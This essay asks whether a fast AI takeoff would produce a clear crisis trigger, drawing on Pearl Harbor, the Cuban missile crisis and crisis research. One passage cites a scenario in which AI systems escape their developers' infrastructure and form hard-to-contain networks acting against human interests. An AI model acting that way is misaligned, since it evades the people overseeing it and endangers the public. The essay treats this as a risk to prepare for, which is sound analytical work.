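# Would an AI takeoff emergency have a recognizable trigger?

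## What a crisis trigger does and why AI may not supply one

Researchers who study emergencies call a crisis fast-burning if it starts suddenly with one visible event. A slow-burning or creeping crisis has no clear beginning or end. It grows through changes that each look manageable, and people can argue for years about whether there is a crisis at all. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) name the Cuban missile crisis as the classic fast-burning case and count antibiotic resistance and COVID-19 among the creeping ones.

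Politicians sometimes begin to treat a creeping danger as urgent only after a particular event, which can come years after the danger began. AIDS had been killing Americans for years before the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis, which, according to Boin and colleagues, took the death of the film star Rock Hudson in 1985. In the Netherlands, experts had warned about organized crime for years before politicians called for a concerted response, the day after an assassin killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his Amsterdam house in September 2019.

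Dangerously fast progress in AI might produce an event of this kind, early or late, or it might produce none.

### AI takeoff and the intelligence explosion

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before, possibly over months or less. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff that AI systems drive by doing the research that produces better AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, and people in the industry now often call the process recursive self-improvement.

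AI companies use their systems to write code, run experiments and improve training methods. As the systems get better at this work, they amount to a larger and faster research staff, which builds a better generation of systems and so enlarges the staff again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on advances in software, because a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once. Better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

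Researchers disagree about whether the self-improvement loop would ever run away. Chan and colleagues list factors that could slow it: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, experiments need computing power and data, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and training a large model can take three months or more. They still think explosive progress is possible, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, reports that critics see the recent milestones as automated coding, not a sign of doom. Scribner also wrote in September that the industry had not yet reached recursive self-improvement.

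How a takeoff would look from outside depends on its speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes three views. The gradual view is that AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and each step reaches the public before the next one comes. The rapid view is that this feedback compresses years of progress into months or weeks, and may do so inside the laboratories before much of it reaches the economy. The third view is that persistent bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory will slow progress, so that a decade or more could pass between the full automation of AI research and systems that far exceed people at nearly everything.

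A gradual takeoff would leave time to act, but it also fits the description of a creeping crisis. Its small, public steps would provide plenty of evidence but no single event that forces a president to drop other business. In a rapid takeoff, there might be a sharp break that nobody outside one company would see.

### Onset, trigger, signal and noise

Onset is the point at which a takeoff or other crisis begins, whether or not anyone knows it. A trigger is an event or measurement that makes decision-makers accept that they must decide now. The two can occur on the same day or years apart.

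In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (2003), the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld define a trigger as the act, event or change that leads decision-makers to perceive a threat to basic values, time pressure and a heightened chance of military hostilities. They date the trigger to when leaders noticed it, judging from diaries, memoirs and speeches, and then count the days to the main response. The current release of the project's data, *Version 16*, covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021. Since perception is part of the definition, a danger that no leader noticed does not count as a foreign policy crisis. The data can therefore show what governments do after a trigger, but not how often a danger arises without one.

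Even the start of an AI takeoff is hard to identify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Sarma and colleagues summarize his view, classifies takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, with minutes to days being fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. A takeoff by Christiano's measure would show up in economic statistics, but one by Bostrom's could run its course inside a laboratory while the economy still looked normal, so two experts with identical data could disagree about whether a takeoff had begun. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky" and leave it for later work.

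Information that points to a particular danger also rarely arrives without irrelevant or conflicting information around it. In "Cuba and Pearl Harbor" (1965), Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote a history of the warnings before Pearl Harbor, called the first kind of information a signal and the second kind noise. Extracts appear in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018).

A false alarm is a warning that people act on although the danger is absent, which wastes effort and makes them slower to believe the next warning. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling listed an alarm that has gone off so often that someone has disconnected it among the ordinary causes of surprise. Egypt exploited a similar weariness before the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes how the Egyptian army held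 an exercise near the Suez Canal every year from the late 1960s, until Israeli analysts mistook the real preparations for another exercise.

### What a trigger supplies

Most obviously, a trigger supplies evidence that leaves little room for argument. Boin and colleagues give explosions and large earthquakes as examples of events that make people's perceptions converge at once. Most threats are less clear. Copple recalls a US military planning session at which the officers agreed that their plan should define "unambiguous warning" of a war, then spent more than 90 minutes disputing one another's definitions and, if anything, finished further apart. These officers were professionals, and they had a long history of wars to draw on. There is no record of an AI takeoff, and a jump in some measure of AI progress would probably be harder to interpret than troop movements.

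Evidence is more likely to prompt action when people know that others have seen it too. An official who raises an alarm alone takes a personal risk, like the watchman Schelling mentions, who is wide awake but expects a scolding if he wakes a senior officer. A public event removes much of that risk because it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. Boin and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that the public's worries, policymakers' concerns and politicians' aims run in separate streams until a "focusing event" lines them up. Progress inside an AI company has no such effect, because only some employees know about it, and an official who hears it from them cannot count on anyone else having heard.

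A trigger also sets a deadline. In Brecher and Wilkenfeld's scheme, leaders are not in a crisis until they see that they have limited time to respond. A creeping crisis gives them more time, but Boin and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if the authorities fail to realize that the time matters. Treating a symptom can make things worse, because people stop paying attention while the underlying threat keeps growing. An AI company could have this effect if it quickly fixed the particular flaw behind an embarrassing incident.

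Someone also has to be responsible for responding. Schelling described responsibility assigned so vaguely that nobody acts, and contingencies that everyone assumes someone else is handling. The navy would at least have to respond to an attack on a naval base, but nobody has that role for fast AI progress. Chan and colleagues note that much of the relevant data will exist only inside the companies, and that current reporting rules either cover internal research use poorly or don't specify which indicators a company must report. Even if a researcher saw a takeoff begin, there might be no official responsible for receiving the report.

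### Three questions about an AI trigger

Whether AI would supply a trigger breaks down into questions that can have different answers:

1. Would there be evidence of onset?
2. Would people with power recognize it?
3. Would it force a decision while action could still help?

Copple takes a similar four-step account of military intelligence from the strategist Thomas Mahnken. An agency must collect the information, analysts must interpret it correctly, leaders must act, and the action must suit the danger. Failure at any one step is enough for a government to be surprised.

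The links can fail separately, as when evidence of a crisis exists but governments don't recognize it. American and British intelligence services warned their governments of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months before the invasion of February 2022. Copple writes that the invasion still caught Germany and France off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

A society can also recognize a crisis without deciding to act. Boin and colleagues observe that a society may see a creeping crisis clearly and choose to live with it because so many people depend on its cause, such as cheap antibiotics or cars that emit carbon. AI could easily become another such case. Chan and colleagues think the automation they worry about could also bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and a leader who interrupted it would have to answer for the delay.

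### Triggers before the harm and triggers that are the harm

Brecher and Wilkenfeld's list of trigger types runs from verbal threats to large-scale attacks, and the types differ greatly in how much a government can still save when they occur. In September 1970, intelligence reports that the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba triggered a crisis for the United States before any harm was done. When South Vietnamese and American forces invaded Laos in February 1971, the invasion was both the trigger for the Laotian government's crisis and the harm itself.

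A trigger that comes before the harm leaves time to act, but its meaning is usually open to argument, and some early triggers will be false alarms. The argument is settled when the harm itself is the trigger, so leaders who insist on certainty are in effect choosing to wait for the damage. Schelling thought people ordinarily hold back until they are sure the moment has come, and that by then it is usually too late.

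Waiting is tolerable when harm comes gradually. When Hudson died and Wiersum was murdered, much of the harm that AIDS and organized crime could do still lay ahead, so a late response was worth a great deal. In discussions of AI, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act as those deaths did. If takeoff is gradual, there should be some warning shots, since weaker systems would disrupt the world before stronger ones arrived. If it is rapid and happens mostly inside laboratories, there may be few or none.

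The policy fails when the harm can't be undone. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that escape their developers' infrastructure and form networks that are hard to contain and act against human interests. They also describe a state that turns a modest military lead into a decisive one. In either case, the people who should respond may no longer be able to by the time the trigger arrives. It would also be too late to create legal and institutional safeguards, which can take years to establish. A trigger for this kind of harm is useful only if it comes before the harm, which means acting on evidence that a reasonable person could still doubt.

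A trigger also has to come early enough that people can notice it, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the point of no return. In 1973 Israel counted on 48 hours of unambiguous warning to call up its reserves and move them to the border. Its senior commanders realized only on October 5 that Egypt was not holding another exercise. Israel called up some of its reserves on the morning of October 6, the day the war began.

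An intelligence explosion would shorten the interval further. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have settled his reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum in 20 minutes. Human thought and institutional schedules would not have sped up to match. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

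## Pearl Harbor and the difficulty of reading warnings in advance

On December 7, 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, killing 2,403 Americans and badly damaging the Pacific Fleet. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials in Washington expected war within days. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the best-known attempt to explain how a government with so much information could be surprised.

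Wohlstetter reconstructed what each office knew before the attack. She worked entirely from public documents, but the National Security Agency still barred publication, and the book came out five years after she finished it, according to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*. She concluded that evidence of the coming attack existed but was scattered across agencies and mixed with signals that pointed elsewhere. Nobody at the center had put it together, and the pattern became obvious only after the attack.

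### The warnings and their rival explanations

On September 24, Tokyo divided Pearl Harbor into five areas and asked its consulate in Honolulu to report on the ships in each. On November 15, it called relations with the United States critical and asked for these reports at least twice a week, in greater secrecy. American translators finished the second message on December 3. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), the Central Intelligence Group's digest of a congressional inquiry's findings on intelligence, notes that no high-ranking officer in Washington saw the importance of these messages at the time.

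The officers had an innocent explanation for the Honolulu berthing reports, because Japan was known for collecting all the information it could and was also investigating naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila. The historian David Kahn, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1982, counted the decrypted messages about ship movements between August 1 and December 6, 1941. Fifty-nine concerned the Philippines, 23 the Panama Canal and only 20 Pearl Harbor. After the war, Japanese officers did not list the berthing reports among the information their attack force had used.

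In late November the US Navy lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers. Its listening stations in Hawaii and the Philippines could follow warships by their radio traffic without reading the messages. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) dates the last signal attributed to the carrier force to November 26, while the Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) puts the start of the carriers' radio silence more than a week earlier. On December 1 the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs after one month instead of the usual six. The next day an intelligence officer told Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, that there was no reliable information about four of the carriers.

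The Office of Naval Intelligence thought most of the Japanese carriers were in home waters, and Kimmel accepted that estimate. A ship in port has little reason to use long-range radio, so an officer who believed the estimate would expect silence. The carriers were in fact crossing the Pacific, and their crews communicated only by flag and signal lamp.

On November 27 the Navy Department sent a message that began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." The message, reproduced in George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, predicted an aggressive Japanese move within days and listed the likely targets as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula north of Malaya, or possibly Borneo. An officer in Hawaii could reasonably have concluded that war was about to start thousands of miles away.

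The Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, sent a similar warning to Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, and told him to report the measures he took. Short replied that he had alerted his command to prevent sabotage, and Marshall did not tell him to do more. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-distance patrols, and Kimmel assumed that the Army would put its radar, antiaircraft guns and fighters on alert.

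The two commanders also disagreed about what counted as a warning. In the first days of December, Kimmel learned that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. Nearly every witness later called this the most important sign of approaching war in those ten days. Kimmel testified that he had not thought it vital, and he did not tell Short. Short testified that the news would have affected him more than anything else. The inquiry found evidence that Short's staff had told him, though two dissenting senators considered the point unproven.

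On the morning of December 7, codebreakers in Washington read an instruction to Japan's ambassador to deliver his government's final note at 1 p.m., which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. The oddly precise time suggested that Japan would act at that hour. The message gave no place, however, and the deadline fell in the middle of the night in Manila, a plausible time to begin the southern invasion Washington expected. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, hesitated to share the information because he believed the Pacific bases were already alert and did not want to confuse them. Marshall tried to warn the bases immediately, but his staff could not reach Hawaii by Army radio, and the officer responsible did not tell him. The warning reached Short after the attack.

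The last warnings came from Oahu. A patrol plane and the destroyer *Ward* sank a small submarine between 6:33 and 6:45 a.m., and the base watch officer had a report at 7:12, according to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*, which printed extracts from the first official inquiry. Radar operators then detected aircraft more than 130 miles away. In a report printed by the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, Navy Secretary Frank Knox wrote that the second lieutenant who took their call knew the carrier *Enterprise* was at sea and decided the planes were probably from it. American bombers were also due from California that morning. Knox believed proper handling of the radar contact would have prevented most of the damage.

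### How accurate information became noise

Much of the noise that obscured the signs of the attack was accurate intelligence. History News Network, summarizing Wohlstetter, lists warnings about Soviet Siberia, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal. Japan did attack the Philippines and the East Indies, though not Siberia or Panama. Analysts who expected a southern offensive were largely right, and each new report of troops moving south gave them more reason to trust a forecast that left out Hawaii.

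American officials had considered the possibility of a raid on Pearl Harbor. Extracts in Time show that in January 1941 the secretary of the navy wrote that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet there, and listed air bombing first among the dangers. In March, the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii, General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, named air attack as the main threat in their estimate and warned that a fast raiding force might arrive without any notice from American intelligence.

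After the attack, the same men testified that they had not expected it. An Army board of inquiry, in the chapter reproduced as ibiblio's *Critical Period*, compared their testimony with their earlier plans. Martin said that, given the information they had, he had seen no more danger of a surprise attack than Short had. Kimmel said that no intelligence had given him reason to believe an air attack was coming. They had accepted that a raid was possible, but this had not changed how they read later reports.

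Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an essay for American intelligence officers, blames the stereotype, held by many Americans, that the Japanese could only copy Western weapons and had eyesight too poor for flying. Foreign military observers in China had watched Japanese forces fight well, but their reports did little to change the popular view. Northridge also describes a professor with no access to secrets who told an audience on December 5 that Japan would probably attack that weekend, with a diversionary raid on Hawaii and the main assault on the Philippines. The forecast shows that an outsider could imagine the attack, but not that a government could have picked out this professor beforehand, since a group of experts meeting that weekend saw little or no likelihood of war in the Pacific.

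In his foreword to the book, Schelling called the general problem a "poverty of expectations", by which he meant "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". He did not think better reading of the signals would cure it. As SKMurphy quotes him, Schelling wanted planners to consider a wide range of contingencies, but he saw that influential planners must also bargain with allies, win budgets from legislators and explain policy to the public. Those tasks are easier when planners focus on a few vivid dangers. A government can therefore neglect an unfamiliar danger even if its officials are intelligent and hardworking.

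Earlier false alarms had made the remaining signals easier to dismiss. In June 1940 the War Department ordered Hawaii to prepare for a raid from across the Pacific, and the garrison stayed on alert for weeks without seeing an enemy. Navy crews had also reported many submarines that turned out not to be there. When the *Ward* reported a real one, officers at the base asked for confirmation, which used up some of the little time left before the attack.

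Secrecy kept the evidence apart. The Army and Navy showed the decrypted diplomatic messages, code-named Magic, to very few people, because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned that the Americans were reading them. According to ibiblio's *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of a Navy inquiry, the codebreakers at Pearl Harbor worked on Japanese naval systems and decrypted no diplomatic traffic. Stark and his chief war planner both thought that Kimmel was receiving Magic, and neither checked in more than six months.

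The restrictions were almost as severe in Washington. The Central Intelligence Group records that the general in charge of the Army's intelligence branch was not allowed to use Magic, although one of his subordinates was on loan to deliver it to others. The director of naval intelligence did not know exactly what warnings the Navy's war planners were sending to the Pacific. Congress's investigators concluded that officials had come to care more about keeping the codebreaking secret than about the information it produced.

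Hindsight then made the evidence look much clearer than it had been. On December 6 the FBI gave officers in Hawaii the transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked a Honolulu resident about aircraft flights, searchlights, ships and flowers. Short and his intelligence chief saw nothing to get excited about, and suggested that the assistant who brought it to them was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". The congressional committee read the same transcript after the attack and thought it pointed directly at Hawaii.

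Some writers have even argued that President Franklin Roosevelt must have known about the attack in advance. Kahn examined this theory in The New York Review of Books, including a Navy radio operator's claim to have copied the coded weather phrase "East wind, rain". The phrase was to mean that relations between Japan and the United States were in danger. The operator remembered a naval weather report in Morse code, but Tokyo had arranged for the phrase to be spoken in a general news broadcast. Even a genuine message would only have confirmed what the burning of codes already suggested, and it would not have identified a target.

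### The arithmetic of a warning

A good signal can leave a rare event improbable. Suppose that an analyst puts the chance of an attack this week at 1%, and then receives a signal that is five times as likely if an attack is coming as if none is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

P(attack given signal) = (0.01 × 5) / (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.05 / 1.04 ≈ 4.8%

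Out of 1,000 such weeks, 10 would bring an attack and 990 would not. If the signal appears in half of the attack weeks and a tenth of the quiet ones, the analyst would see it in 5 attack weeks and 99 quiet weeks. An alarm based on this signal alone would be false about 95% of the time.

A second signal of the same strength would raise the probability to about 20%, and a third to about 56%, if the signals are independent. Three reports that all trace back to one listening station would raise it much less. The secrecy made an attack harder to foresee because it kept signals apart. If three offices each hold one of the signals, each may reasonably estimate the probability at 4.8%, while someone who had all three would think an attack more likely than not.

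The starting probability matters just as much. The same signal that raises one analyst's estimate from 0.1% to 0.5% would raise another's from 10% to 36%. An AI takeoff has no precedent on which to base a starting probability, so experts could agree on the strength of a signal and still disagree about whether the danger was negligible or urgent.

The probability alone does not settle whether to raise the alarm. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real attack. Assume for simplicity that a correct alert prevents the loss and costs nothing itself. An alert then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because it is wasted only if no attack comes. Staying quiet has an expected cost of *pM*. The alert is the cheaper choice when:

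(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 4.8%, and the single signal in the example is barely enough to justify an alarm. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9% and the analyst should not raise the alarm. When the danger is severe enough, the right policy produces many more false alarms than true ones, so *F* has to include any loss of trust in later warnings.

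### What waiting adds

An analyst can also wait for more information. In the example, with *F* = 1 and *M* = 20, alerting today has an expected loss of about 0.95. Suppose that tomorrow's intelligence will settle the question, and that an attack, if one is coming, has a one-in-ten chance of arriving too soon for a response that starts tomorrow. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.048 × 0.1 × 20, or about 0.1, which makes it a much better choice. This changes if tomorrow's intelligence is likely to be ambiguous too, or if the response takes so long that a day's delay would be fatal.

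Blum and Paté-Cornell built a mathematical model of this choice and applied it to the last days before Pearl Harbor. Their hypothetical analyst starts with probabilities for Japan's target and the urgency of the carriers' orders. She then estimates where the carriers might be, revises the estimate every 12 hours based on their radio silence, and projects when they could reach each target. She compares the expected loss from issuing an alert now with that from issuing it later. To be useful, an alert must come at least two days before an attack on Oahu, or seven days before an attack on Singapore.

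Blum and Paté-Cornell's model started with a 6.2% chance that the carriers were bound for Oahu. A breakdown in diplomacy and reports of new Japanese task forces raised this to 9.5%, but the chance that they were bound for Manila Bay rose to 85.5%. The model then treated the radio silence as evidence. The longer it lasted, the less likely it became that the carriers were about to attack nearby Manila, and the more likely that they were on a long voyage. On December 5, the estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within four days was still only about half a percent.

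An alert for Oahu was nevertheless justified under the model on December 2, five days before the attack, because Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that missing an attack would be 100,000 times as bad as issuing an alert. At that ratio, an attack probability of about 1 in 100,000 would justify an alert if waiting had no value. But waiting did have value in the model, because American commanders wanted to delay war while reinforcements reached the Philippines, so the analyst held off until the fleet might need the warning.

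The date is less impressive than it looks because it depends on figures that Blum and Paté-Cornell chose from their own sense of history. They found almost no record of how American leaders weighed the harm of an alert against the harm of a successful raid. If an alert had been a hundredth as harmful as a raid, the threshold would have been around 1%, and a probability of half a percent would not have reached it. The model also treats war as certain to come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never entirely false. That assumption was fair in December 1941, but in a dispute over whether an AI takeoff will happen at all, it would assume the answer.

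The exercise does show that an analyst can recommend precautions without thinking an attack likely. Naval intelligence asked where the carriers probably were and concluded that they were at home. A commander also needed to know what he would lose if that conclusion was wrong, and how easily he could protect himself. But this kind of calculation cannot correct its own starting assumptions. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that their model can raise alarms only about crises that somebody has already imagined, so it does not solve Schelling's problem.

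### Was the decisive signal there at all?

Kahn disagreed with Wohlstetter's view that the relevant material was available but buried under irrelevant material. He replied in The New York Review of Books that no intercept had ever mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Japanese officers carried every message that named the target by hand, and the attack force kept off the radio. To predict the raid, the United States would have needed spies in Japanese government offices, regular flights over the Japanese fleet, or listening posts on ships near Japan, all of which it would have had to arrange years earlier. On this view, the United States failed because it had not collected the necessary intelligence, and better analysis could not have made up for that.

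Kahn argues persuasively that none of the signs in the days before December 7 would have supported a forecast of a raid on Oahu on a particular Sunday. The berthing reports, the burned codes and the missing carriers were all consistent with an attack on Hawaii, but also with a war that began in the Philippines and Malaya.

His argument is weaker for the final hours. The *Ward* had sunk a submarine outside the harbor, and radar operators had detected the attacking planes, so the Americans had collected direct evidence and then failed to act on it. Other cases fall between collection and analysis. The Central Intelligence Group mentions several significant intercepts that nobody had translated by the time of the attack, including Tokyo's first question about some of the fleet's defenses.

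Commanders could also have protected the fleet without predicting the attack. Japanese radio operators tracked the American patrol planes for several days and found that they were all flying southwest of Oahu, while the attack came from the north. A wider search would have required only a belief that a raid was possible, which Kimmel had put in writing in February. But it would have worn out crews and aircraft that he was saving for the war he expected, so the decision depended on how much harm a false alarm would do.

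The political scientist Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), gives a different account of what was missing before Pearl Harbor. He argues that broad strategic warnings rarely prevent attacks, however many there are, and that intelligence succeeds when it is precise enough to act on and reaches leaders willing to listen. He contrasts Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when Navy codebreakers worked out Japan's target and approximate timing, and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them enough to send his carriers to wait for the Japanese fleet.

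Dahl's two conditions fit both battles, but they may not be independent. Nimitz had taken over a fleet that had just suffered a surprise attack, and he was already at war. It is hard to know how he would have received the same intelligence in November 1941. If leaders become receptive mainly after a disaster, they may not heed even a precise warning of the first one.

Richard Betts, another political scientist, doubted that any reform would remove the problem. In "Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable" (1978), he argued that the evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, and that the most serious errors tend to come from the leaders who receive intelligence rather than the people who collect it. Remedies also create new problems. Analysts who warn more readily will raise more false alarms, and leaders soon learn to discount an official whose job is to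 argue the opposite case.

The threshold rule largely supports Betts. If the quality of the evidence stays the same, a government can reduce its misses only by accepting more false alarms. It can improve the evidence, as Kahn wanted, but an enemy who knows this will try harder to hide. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), Betts advised governments to design defenses that would still work if leaders responded late, though he did not conclude that warning is useless. Applying this advice to an AI takeoff would mean preparing measures that officials could use even if they failed to recognize its beginning.

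The congressional investigators were more hopeful about reform. They called for a complete merger of Army and Navy intelligence and for career intelligence officers. But they only partly believed witnesses who blamed the system, because they thought no amount of coordination could make up for a lack of alertness and imagination.

### The attack as the trigger

At Pearl Harbor, the onset came before the trigger. The Japanese carriers sailed on November 26, and for the next eleven days American leaders could have acted on what they knew, but nothing forced them to decide whether Hawaii was in danger. The attack settled that question within minutes. Congress declared war on Japan the next day, after Americans had argued for years about whether to stay out of foreign wars.

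Unlike the intercepted messages, the attack needed no interpretation, and everyone knew about it at once. Wohlstetter later compared Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American leaders got their evidence before any attack. At Pearl Harbor, the proof was the attack itself, so it came too late to prevent the damage. The raid crippled American striking power for more than a year, by Northridge's estimate, but the country kept the shipyards, factories and population it needed to recover.

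## Cuba in 1962 and the banks in 2008, where an event forced decisions

In October 1962, photographs from an American flight revealed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba before anyone had fired one, and President Kennedy announced his response eight days after the flight. In September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system 18 days later. Officials had argued over the evidence for weeks before the photographs, and for more than a year before Lehman's collapse.

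### Refugee reports and the Soviet buildup

Cuban refugees had reported Soviet missiles so often that few officials still paid attention. In an internal review, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, the CIA officer Richard Lehman (1962) noted that the agency had received several hundred reports of Soviet weapons before August 1960, some describing intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had not yet supplied Cuba with any weapons at that time.

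In late July 1962, Soviet ships began to reach Cuba in unprecedented numbers. On August 29, an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles. The Soviet Union had sent the same missile to other friendly governments, so most officials took the discovery as a sign that it was helping Cuba defend itself.

Witnesses could also mistake the antiaircraft missiles for ballistic missiles. In "Cuba and Pearl Harbor: Hindsight and Foresight" (1965), reprinted for trainees in the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimates* (1967), Wohlstetter notes that an antiaircraft missile was about 30 feet long and the body of a ballistic missile almost 60. But most witnesses had seen these objects at night, in motion and through closed shutters. According to Clark (2021), Soviet intelligence added to the confusion by passing accurate details of the deployment to exile groups that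 American analysts distrusted, and the analysts dismissed the details.

Sherman Kent's *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) discusses more than a thousand reports from human observers in the six months before October 14. The CIA's inspector general had found eight that could have referred to offensive missiles. Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the government's intelligence estimates, thought two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and think. None of these had reached Washington by September 19, when the board's estimate on Cuba became official.

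### The estimate and the director who disagreed

The CIA's September 19 estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), concluded that the main purpose of the buildup was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The analysts saw that a ballistic missile base in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but in a passage Kent quotes, they judged such a base "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". The Soviet Union had never put these missiles even in its Eastern European satellites, and the analysts thought its leaders would surely expect a dangerous American reaction.

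The missiles were probably already in Cuba. According to Lehman's reconstruction, the freighter *Omsk* had brought the first large pieces of equipment to the port of Mariel on September 7 or 8, and trucks had begun moving them at night to San Cristóbal, west of Havana, around September 17.

Kent blamed the error on the Soviet leaders, who had badly misjudged how the United States would react. He found it hard to fault analysts for failing to reason the same way. He also rejected the obvious remedy of assuming the worst about an adversary, because readers would either tire of the alarms or panic.

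Lehman was more critical. He thought the estimate gave too little weight to the pace of the buildup and to the likelihood that Soviet crews were manning the new sites. That summer, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands, Soviet crews had also taken submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command, which showed that the Soviet Union would take greater risks than before. Kent wrote well about the habits of thought that mislead analysts, but Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concludes from this case that knowing about such habits does not keep people from falling into them.

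CIA director John McCone disagreed with his own agency's estimate. *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31* records that he had raised the possibility of medium-range missiles at a meeting on August 10. In September he sent a series of cables to Washington from his honeymoon on the French Riviera. He could not see why the Soviet Union would build such expensive air defenses unless it had something to hide behind them. After reading the estimate's conclusions, he added that a missile base would be so valuable in bargaining over other disputes that Soviet leaders might take unexpected risks to get one.

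McCone was right about the missiles, but his colleagues had reasons to discount his warning. He had no direct evidence, and he was a fiercely anti-communist Republican in a Democratic administration. In August he had also suggested staging a fake attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro, as Holland (2005) recounts in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*. By Bayes' rule, an alarm is weak evidence if the person raising it would probably have done so even if there were no missiles. His main argument was also partly mistaken, because the Soviet plan called for the SA-2s to protect the missiles from air attack, while Khrushchev relied on camouflage to hide them from cameras.

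### The gap in the photography

Aerial photographs could have settled the disagreement, but for more than five weeks no American plane photographed the right place. Two incidents had made U-2 flights politically awkward. One U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace on August 30, and another, flown from Taiwan, was lost over China about ten days later. The SA-2 sites in Cuba were now also a danger to flights over the island.

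On September 10, Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to the CIA's plan for long flights across the island. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had asked that morning whether anyone planning the missions might want to provoke an incident. The officials settled on four flights. Two would stay over international waters, and two would cross small parts of central and eastern Cuba. None would cover western Cuba, where the first missiles were going. The CIA also canceled any flight if forecasters expected clouds over more than a quarter of the sky, which delayed the schedule by weeks during hurricane season.

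McCone learned the extent of the restrictions when he returned to Washington in late September. On October 4 he told the group supervising operations against Cuba that the restrictions had left the CIA unable to say whether the Soviet Union was building an offensive base.

Meanwhile, CIA officers had combined an agent's report of secret work near San Cristóbal with two refugee accounts of large missiles heading west, and they marked a small area on a map. They feared that officials would distrust a flight request from the CIA, so they asked a colonel at the Defense Intelligence Agency to submit it. Wohlstetter, relying on congressional testimony, gave the credit to the head of that agency.

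On October 9 the group recommended one quick pass over western Cuba, after hearing an estimate that the plane had a one-in-six chance of being shot down. Weather and pilot training delayed the flight until October 14. Major Richard Heyser then took 928 photographs in six minutes. The next afternoon, analysts in Washington recognized medium-range ballistic missiles in them.

The historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would have changed nothing. Holland thinks it more useful to ask what would have happened if the Americans had found them later. If they had found them a week to ten days later, some would already have been ready to launch, by analysts' estimates, and Kennedy might have had less time and worse options. Holland's argument is speculative, but the margin was clearly small, and another spell of bad weather could have caused such a delay.

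### What the photographs settled

Bundy told Kennedy about the photographs at 8:45 on the morning of October 16, and the president's advisers gathered just before noon. The JFK Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) includes a transcript of their discussion. Arthur Lundahl, who ran the center that analyzed the film, showed the group a launch site and two military camps in west-central Cuba. One camp held at least fourteen canvas-covered trailers, each 67 feet long. Sidney Graybeal, a missile specialist, compared the measurements with those of missiles the Soviet army had paraded through Moscow.

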